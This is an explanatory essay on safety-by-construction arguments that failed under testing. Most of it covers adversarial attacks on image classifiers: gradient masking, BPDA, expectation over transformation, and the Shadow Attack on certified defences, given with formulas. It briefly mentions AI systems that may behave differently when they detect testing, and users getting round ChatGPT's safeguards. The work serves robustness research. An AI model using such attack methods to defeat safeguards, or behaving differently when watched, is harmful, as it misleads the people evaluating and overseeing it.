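# Safety-by-construction arguments that failed when tested

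## What is a safety-by-construction argument, and how can one fail?

A safety-by-construction argument, or structural argument, is an argument that a system has a safety property because of its design or a theorem about it. A company might argue that its AI assistant cannot leak customer records because the assistant has no connection to the internet, or that an image classifier will not misread a slightly defaced road sign because a mathematical proof rules the mistake out. Neither argument relies on how the system has behaved so far. In an argument from observed behaviour, by contrast, testers run the system many times, record what it does, and infer that it will continue to behave well.

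Engineers use both design arguments and testing to show that a system is safe, but the balance varies by field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses aircraft as an example. Manufacturers test aircraft, for instance by checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but an aircraft counts as safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. For AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that safety arguments most often rest on empirical evidence. It describes a shift "from design justification to behavioural justification" and attributes it to how AI systems are made, since nobody writes a large AI model line by line to a specification, and developers discover much of what it can do after training.

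### Why argue from structure

No one can test a serious system on every input. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains the much-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. It illustrates the limits of testing with a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. The circuit accepts 2⁵⁴ pairs of numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and might miss whole classes of awkward ones. Dijkstra concluded that convincing grounds for trusting the circuit had to come from reasoning about its internal structure.

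Random testing is unlikely to catch very rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a typical requirement for life-critical software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so testing a single copy until the first failure would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

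Both calculations assume that inputs arrive at random, and in much the same way in testing as in use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI developers can rely on either assumption. People who want to misuse a system search for inputs that break it. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk systems provide a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that the system meets a mathematical statement of what is acceptable, given a mathematical model of the world around it. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4%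 per decade.

A proof covers every input at once, but only if its assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system against a precise specification, as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the most capable AI models. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, says that verification covers all the cases within a model, and that the guarantee is only as good as the model.

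### Three premises, three gaps

Written out in full, a structural argument has three premises:

1. The deployed system has structure S.
2. Anything with structure S has property P.
3. P is the property that safety needs.

If all three premises hold, the system is safe, and we can know this without watching it run. The argument fails if any premise is false.

Suppose a car maker argues that its car is safe on a certain mountain road because it cannot exceed 100 km/h. The premises are that the car has a governor, a device that monitors the speed and cuts the fuel at 100 km/h, that a car with such a governor cannot go faster than 100 km/h, and that a car that cannot go faster than 100 km/h is safe on this road.

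Now an owner fits tyres with a circumference one tenth larger. The governor's sensor counts turns of the wheel, and each turn now carries the car a tenth further, so the sensor reads 100 when the car is doing 110. This is an *implementation gap*, where the deployed system lacks the structure that the safety argument assumes. Dijkstra admitted causing something similar while implementing the programming language ALGOL 60. The implementers made the test "x = y" true when two numbers differed only in the last digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c, so a proof that used this step would not have applied to that implementation. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) quotes a warning from the computer scientist Donald Knuth to beware of bugs in a piece of code that he had "only proved" correct and had not tried.

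If the car has its standard tyres back and goes down a steep hill, the governor cuts the fuel at 100 as it should, but gravity takes the car to 120. This is an *inference gap*, because the structure is present but the property does not follow from it. Cutting the fuel removes only one source of acceleration, but the maker needed to remove all of them.

Facts about the surroundings, like the slope of a road, are easy to leave out of premise 2. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) includes them in a close forerunner of the three-premise form. Jackson's example is a lift that should stop level with a floor. The sensor at the floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor when the sensor switches on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor. Jackson writes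 the relation as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that one can deduce the requirement (R) from the facts about the environment (E) and the machine's specification (S). If worn brakes let the car coast for 12 inches, it stops nearly four inches too high and passengers trip, even though the program still meets its specification.

With the right tyres and on level ground, the car never exceeds 100, just as its maker proved. But the road has a bend that is safe only up to 60, and the car enters it at 90 and leaves the road. This is a *specification gap*, because the property the maker proved is not the property that matters for safety.

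On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, because its radar was reflecting off the risen moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) argues that proving the warning system correct would not have prevented the error. A correctness proof relates a program to a model of the world, and the designers' model did not include the moonrise. Smith saw no theory that could relate the model to the world itself. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. If Leveson is right, the specification gap causes most of these accidents, and better proofs about code will not close it.

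The wording of an argument partly determines which kind of gap explains its failure. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, give a real counterpart to the governor, Lufthansa flight 2904, which crashed in 1993. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The system used pulses from a wheel sensor to detect this movement. That works as long as the wheels turn when the plane moves, but they may not turn if they slide over a wet surface. If the designers claimed that reverse thrust works whenever the plane is moving on the runway, the structure did not deliver the property, and the gap is one of inference. If they claimed only that it works whenever pulses arrive, the claim was true, and the gap is one of specification. It is fairest to take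 the premises as the argument's advocates stated them, though advocates are not always explicit enough to settle which gap it was.

### Broken arguments and false conclusions

Premise 2 often rests on a theorem. The theorem may be false, usually because of an error in its proof, or it may be true but applied to a system that does not meet its conditions. OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and protecting them against forgery, involved both mistakes. Its designers presented it as provably secure, and it entered an ISO standard in 2009. Ten years later, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) described practical attacks. OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 does not always respect. The security result for the component was therefore true but misapplied, and the security claim for the whole scheme was false. When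 a theorem is misapplied, engineers can sometimes fix the problem by changing the system to meet the theorem's conditions, but if the theorem is false, meeting its conditions does not guarantee safety.

A broken argument can still have a true conclusion. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found a flaw in it eleven years later, but the statement turned out to be true. Similarly, an inspector who finds oversized tyres on the governed car has shown that the maker's argument no longer supports its claim. The car may still never pass 100, perhaps because its engine is too weak, so the claim has not been refuted. Clocking the car at 110 would refute it.

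Redundancy is a less clear-cut example. Two components that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could apply to several AI models screening for malicious inputs, under the same assumption. Butler and Finelli examined the assumption for ordinary software, where engineers run separately written versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. They concluded that experiments cannot justify it at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. This leaves the redundancy argument unsupported at those rates, which is a weaker finding than showing that all the versions fail on the same input.

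### Safety cases, attackers and explanations

A structural argument may form part of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For the governed car, the claim would be that the car is safe on the mountain road, the evidence might be a workshop record of the governor cutting the fuel at 100, and the argument would be the reasoning that connects the two. Assessors then have to decide how much weight to give that reasoning relative to road test results.

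If somebody may try to make the system fail, the claim also needs a *threat model*, which states the limits on what an attacker knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues observe that without one, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. They recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows the whole design, except for a small secret such as an encryption key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a slightly lower minimum, which is that the attacker should know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send it queries. The limits also apply to anyone testing the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that succeeds on a different measure does not disprove the claim. It does expose a specification gap, and it may show that the claim was of little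 use.

Many of these attacks use *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′, where D measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small limit. For a photograph, this might mean that no pixel changes by more than ε.

An *adaptive test* uses knowledge of the system to target its weakest point. Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive tests to be of very limited use. Researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may defeat them all and still have an obvious weakness. For example, the governed car could run on a flat track for a year without incident, but a tester who had read the design would try it on a hill.

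Some structural arguments depend on the model displaying its reasons so that an overseer can catch the bad ones. This requires the explanations to have high *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of a postcode but displays "income too low", the explanation is unfaithful even if the income really is low, and an overseer looking for discrimination would approve the decision.

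### The choice of cases

The cases below come from machine learning and neighbouring parts of computing, some of which have used proofs for much longer. In each case, someone publicly made a structural argument detailed enough for others to identify its premises. Someone then put the argument to a test it could have passed, and it failed or held only in part.

The collection includes only arguments that failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such arguments fail. The same twenty failures would appear here whether engineers had made twenty-five structural arguments or two thousand, and nobody keeps a register of them all. Arguments that survive their tests probably also attract less notice than those that fail. The closest thing to a failure rate is a remark about one field by Carlini and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences against adversarial examples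 quickly turn out to be incorrect. It would be a mistake to apply that remark to compilers with machine-checked proofs, where the arguments and the tests are very different.

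## Why did image classifiers that hid their gradients look robust?

From about 2015, researchers proposed many ways to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. Several relied, sometimes implicitly, on the same structural argument: attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, so a classifier without a usable gradient should be safe.

### What the gradient gives an attacker

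An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and gives a probability for each possible label. The *loss* measures how far these probabilities are from the correct answer. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, while an attacker instead adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take thousands of runs of the model. A single backward calculation through the network gives all these rates at once.

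The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and limits the total change so that no pixel value changes by more than ε.

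The argument for hiding the gradient has three premises: the classifier has no usable gradient, a classifier without a usable gradient has no adversarial examples within ε, and the absence of such examples is the property required for safety. A classifier that takes a single number as input is enough to disprove the second premise.

Suppose the classifier rounds its input to one decimal place, then answers "cat" if the result is below 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. The input 0.44 rounds to 0.4, so the answer is "cat". Inputs of 0.439 and 0.441 also round to 0.4, so the gradient at 0.44 is zero and gives an attacker no direction to move in. But 0.46 rounds to 0.5, so a change of 0.02 flips the label. Rounding even makes this input easier to attack, because without it the attacker would have to reach 0.5.

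This argument has an inference gap. The first premise is right that the gradient is zero, but that describes the loss at one point, and the defender needs to know about every point within ε. A limit on the slope throughout that region would give protection, because an output that changes by at most k per unit of distance cannot change by more than kε. Rounding has no such limit, because its output jumps at 0.45. The attacker's search stopped because it had no gradient to follow, which doesn't show whether there was an adversarial input within ε.

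### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues made an early and influential version of the argument in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They reasoned that large gradients make attacks easy, because small changes to the image then produce large changes in the output, and that a defender should therefore smooth the model to shrink its gradients.

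Their method works on the last stage of the network, the *softmax*, which turns raw scores called *logits* into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for label i, the probability of that label is

Fᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ e^(zₗ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as the training labels for a second network of the same design, and trains that one at the same temperature. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets T back to 1.

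Papernot and colleagues showed that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks the gradients. Returning T to 1 after training was harder to justify. Their intuition was that training had stored the lower sensitivity in the weights, where changing the temperature would not affect it, but they acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

Distillation looked very effective in experiments. Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They tried to make the network give each image each of the nine wrong labels by altering at most 112 input values. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It also made most of the gradients almost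 disappear. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the gradients had vanished. The shrinking result assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. Because the softmax divided the logits by 100 during training, the network learned to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

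At T = 1, division by T no longer shrinks these huge logits. Suppose the winning label's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. The runner-up's probability, relative to the winner's, falls from e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. A standard 32-bit number cannot hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient also becomes zero.

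Dividing all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the distilled network gives every image the same label at T = 100 as at T = 1 and has the same adversarial examples at both settings. But at T = 100, its gradients are large enough for an attack to use. Carlini and Wagner restored the division and made two other small changes to the earlier attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, compared with the claimed 0.45%, by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

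Carlini and Wagner (2016) then built three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, each designed to keep the change to the image small on a different measure of distance. They report that all three succeeded on 100% of the images they tried against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation still had some benefit because it forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, but this was far from the near-immunity in the original results. The average Euclidean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, on a scale where turning one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1.

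A follow-up report supporting the defence, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), found that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this, but were surprised that the attack still failed after they divided the logits by T, and could not explain why. This result does little to support the defence, since other attacks found adversarial examples for the same kind of network every time. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, says that Papernot and colleagues later extended defensive distillation to deal with its numerical instabilities. The survey classifies the defence as a case of *gradient masking*, the general name for defences that leave attackers without useful gradients.

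### Three ways to lose a gradient, and three ways round

Distillation masked gradients as a side effect of training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called this masking *obfuscated gradients* and found three forms of it.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence is numerically unstable or includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding or thermometer encoding. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

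The answer is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, but swaps the awkward step for a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient backwards. Many defences clean the image with a function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. Cleaning should leave an image almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can treat its slope as 1. At a particular image x̂ this gives

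∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In the rounding example, the attacker at 0.44 calculates how the loss would change if the rounded value, 0.4, were free to move. The loss for "cat" rises as that value moves towards 0.5, so the attacker steps upwards. One step of 0.02 reaches 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the label flips. The approximate gradient was enough to find the right direction. The substitute should be used only in the backward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward calculation, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

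**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker therefore averages over many choices, a method called *expectation over transformation*. If t is a random transformation drawn from a set T, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

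where E is the average over T and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. Against one defence, which switches off neurons at random, ten draws per step were enough.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence feeds the image through a long series of calculations. The overall gradient is the product of the slopes at every step. If each of 100 steps halves the effect of a change, about 10⁻³⁰ of the effect is left at the end. If each step doubles it, the gradient becomes too large to be useful.

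An attacker can use a *change of variables* to get around g, a long cleaning process that makes an image more like a normal one. The attacker looks for a function h that produces only images that g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, and doesn't have to differentiate through g.

### Nine defences at one conference

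Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no formal guarantee. The attacker could see the network and its weights but could not predict its random choices, and had to stay within the limits each paper set.

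The table gives the share of images that each model still labelled correctly under attack. Where a paper combined its defence with adversarial training, the figures are for the defence alone. A dash means *Obfuscated Gradients* quotes no comparable claim. Each limit caps the change to any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, except the two marked "average", which cap the root-mean-square change over the whole image.

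| Defence | Images | Limit | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 average | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
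| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 average | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The first seven defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that their attacks completely broke six of them and partly broke Defense-GAN. The attacks stayed within the limits each paper set, so they refuted the papers' claims as well as the arguments behind them.

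Most of the defenders had tried to attack their own systems, and some had taken the difficulty of the attack as a reason for confidence. The random resizing paper tested an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the model still classified 32.8% of images correctly. The paper dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues made one possible by averaging over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. PixelDefend likewise ruled out an attack on the whole system because its gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation, but BPDA avoided both problems.

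Hidden gradients can also weaken a defence that works, as happened with thermometer encoding. Its proposers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone, because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one. The original results already suggested a problem. Adversarial examples borrowed from a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model lowered it only to 80%, even though full access should make an attack at least as effective.

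The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality failed for another reason. It compares an image's distances to its neighbours inside the network. Earlier experiments had found that these distances were unusual for adversarial examples. Its proposers had not intended it as a defence, but they tried to evade it without success. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and looked for adversarial examples that the classifier would misclassify with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of untouched images.

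Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a separate image generator can produce, and then classifies the replacement. Its designers assumed that adversarial examples lie outside the generator's range. Attackers disproved this with a change of variables. They searched for an input z to the generator G that made G(z) both close to the original image and misclassified, and they succeeded every time. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged and misclassify them all. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and often changed these examples enough that they were classified correctly. Against the real system the attackers had to use BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. The defence thus kept some of its accuracy because its search was imprecise, which is a poor basis for a safety argument.

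### Why adversarial training held

*Adversarial training* means attacking a model during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. In the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented at the same conference, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change δ, of size at most ε, to each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. If developers could do this search exactly, a low loss would show that the training images had no adversarial examples within ε. In practice they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which may miss the worst change. The method therefore depends, much as the broken defences did, on a search that can fail.

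Adversarial training survived testing because it does not interfere with an attacker's search for images that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks on Madry and colleagues' model worked normally and succeeded on many images, as expected of a model that is partly robust and does not hide its gradients. Madry and colleagues had also run strong attacks and claimed no more than those attacks supported. Cascade adversarial training, a variant, also survived, and its modest claim of 16% accuracy under attack was nearly correct.

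However, the attack used in training has to be strong. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on separate CIFAR-10 models trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at different limits on the change to each colour value. The model trained with changes of up to 4/255 kept 61.58% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. The model trained with changes of up to 8/255 fell to 0.00%, a collapse researchers call catastrophic overfitting. It still labelled 84.89% of ordinary images correctly, so testing it only on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

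Adversarial training also has limits outside its proposers' claim. Athalye and colleagues point out that training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection on others. They also note that earlier work had found adversarial training hard to apply to ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs. Later work has reduced the second problem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained much larger models on web-scale data and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points on the per-pixel measure.

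### How robust are the best models now?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, of 44.04%. Several years of better attacks have lowered this accuracy by only about three points from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured.

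The best confirmed result on the leaderboard is 73.71%, for a model that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained adversarially with 300 million synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% with a different type of network. Even the best models therefore misclassify about a quarter of these small photographs under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best confirmed figure on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

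Hidden gradients still inflate some robustness scores a little. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses no gradients, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that this makes inflated scores unlikely, but it did not prevent one in the case of MeanSparse. This method adds a step to an already trained model to suppress small variations in its internal features, and it appeared to raise the record to 75.28%. Using BPDA to get past the added step lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same model without MeanSparse. RobustBench shows the same pattern for a second CIFAR-10 model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. The error is now about two points rather than fifty because the underlying model is itself robust.

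Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with the best non-robust ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models label 93.65% of unaltered images correctly on average, against 99.50% for the best non-robust model. On ImageNet the gap is 13 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design rather than adversarial training, but for most models a gap remains when Bunzel compares similar designs.

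Larger models and more data will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original labels no longer fitted. This is a small specification gap in the test, since a model loses a point for recognizing that a picture labelled "horse" no longer looks like one.

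## What does a robustness certificate prove, and how were certified systems fooled?

The defences in the previous section looked robust because attacks on them had failed, but a better attack might still succeed. A *certificate* is a proof, for one input, that no change within a stated size alters the model's answer. If the proof is correct and applies to the system in use, no attack within that size can work, including attacks not yet invented.

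A *verifier* is a program that produces such proofs. It is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. A sound verifier may still fail to prove some true statements; one that proves all of them is *complete*.

A safety argument based on a certificate assumes that the deployed system computes the function in the proof, that this function's answer stays the same for input changes up to the stated size, and that a stable answer makes the system safe. Researchers have found certified systems that failed on each of these points.

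### Certifying with noise

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier, the base classifier, into a new one that takes a vote. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the base classifier on all of them. The most common label is the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the first tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose a noisy copy gets the top label with probability at least p_A, and any other given label with probability at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is less than

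R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case for the defender, a base classifier with a flat boundary between two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the image must be 1.28σ from the boundary, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image 0.64 straight towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, and the vote is tied. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that no other base classifier can lose votes faster than this one. The guarantee therefore requires no knowledge of the base classifier's design and works for networks of any size. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point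 Arithmetic*, called randomized smoothing the only certification method so far that scaled to ImageNet.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it. In the usual practice that Voráček and Hein describe, it classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the input and uses a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so each certificate carries that small risk of error. The number of copies also limits the radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 agree.

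### Certifying with intervals

*Interval bound propagation* uses intervals instead of random samples. If each number in the image can change by up to ε, the verifier replaces it with an interval and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take.

Suppose an image has only two numbers, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. If the first neuron calculates 2x₁ − x₂, its output ranges from 2(0.4) − 0.5 = 0.3 to 2(0.6) − 0.3 = 0.9. If the second calculates x₂ − x₁, its output ranges from 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the second interval becomes 0 to 0.1. If the two neurons give the scores for "cat" and "dog", the lowest "cat" score, 0.3, is above the highest "dog" score, 0.1, and the verifier can issue a certificate.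 In a deeper network, these intervals would be the inputs to the next layer.

The intervals are often wider than they need to be. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two terms as unrelated. The verifier may therefore fail to certify a robust image, but in exact arithmetic it never certifies a fragile one. Developers can reduce the extra width by training the network to keep its intervals narrow. Other verifiers track how the terms are related, or pass the whole problem to an optimization program, but they take longer to run.

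### True certificates for wrong labels

Both methods certify against changes that are small on a particular measure of distance. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for changes that are large on that measure but still look natural. Their *Shadow Attack* makes smooth areas of an image lighter or darker, much as a shadow would. For a wrong label ȳ, it searches for the change δ that maximizes

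−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s D(δ)

L is the loss measured against the wrong label, so the first term is highest when the model assigns that label with high confidence. The other terms are penalties that keep the change hard to notice. C grows with the average change to each colour, TV with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and D with the differences between the changes to red, green and blue. Each λ sets the weight of its penalty. The search has no fixed limit on the size of δ.

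Ghiasi and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing by averaging the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. The attack pushes the copies towards the same wrong label, and the certified radius grows as more copies agree. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a strong certificate. On CIFAR-10, the attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier gave an answer. A more restricted version, which changed all three colour channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%.

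The table gives the average certified radius for natural and attacked images.

| Images | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images were given wrong labels with larger radii than natural images received. On ImageNet, the radii were nearly equal at the lowest noise level, but the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels, where an unusually small radius would have given a defender some warning. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target labels on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

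The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained for interval bound propagation. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value, these networks certified correct labels for 28–29% of natural images and wrong labels for about 33% of attacked images.

The certificates were still true. The certificate for the altered swan guarantees that every image within R of it gets the same label, and they all get the label "hook". The original photograph lies further away than R, so its different label does not contradict the certificate. This is a specification gap, because the proof covers whether a label is stable and safety needs the label to be right. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's theorem does not guarantee that a label is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that their attack does not invalidate the certificates, and warn against using a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.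 The safety argument fails when a developer uses one that way, for example by letting a car act on a road sign whenever the certified radius is large.

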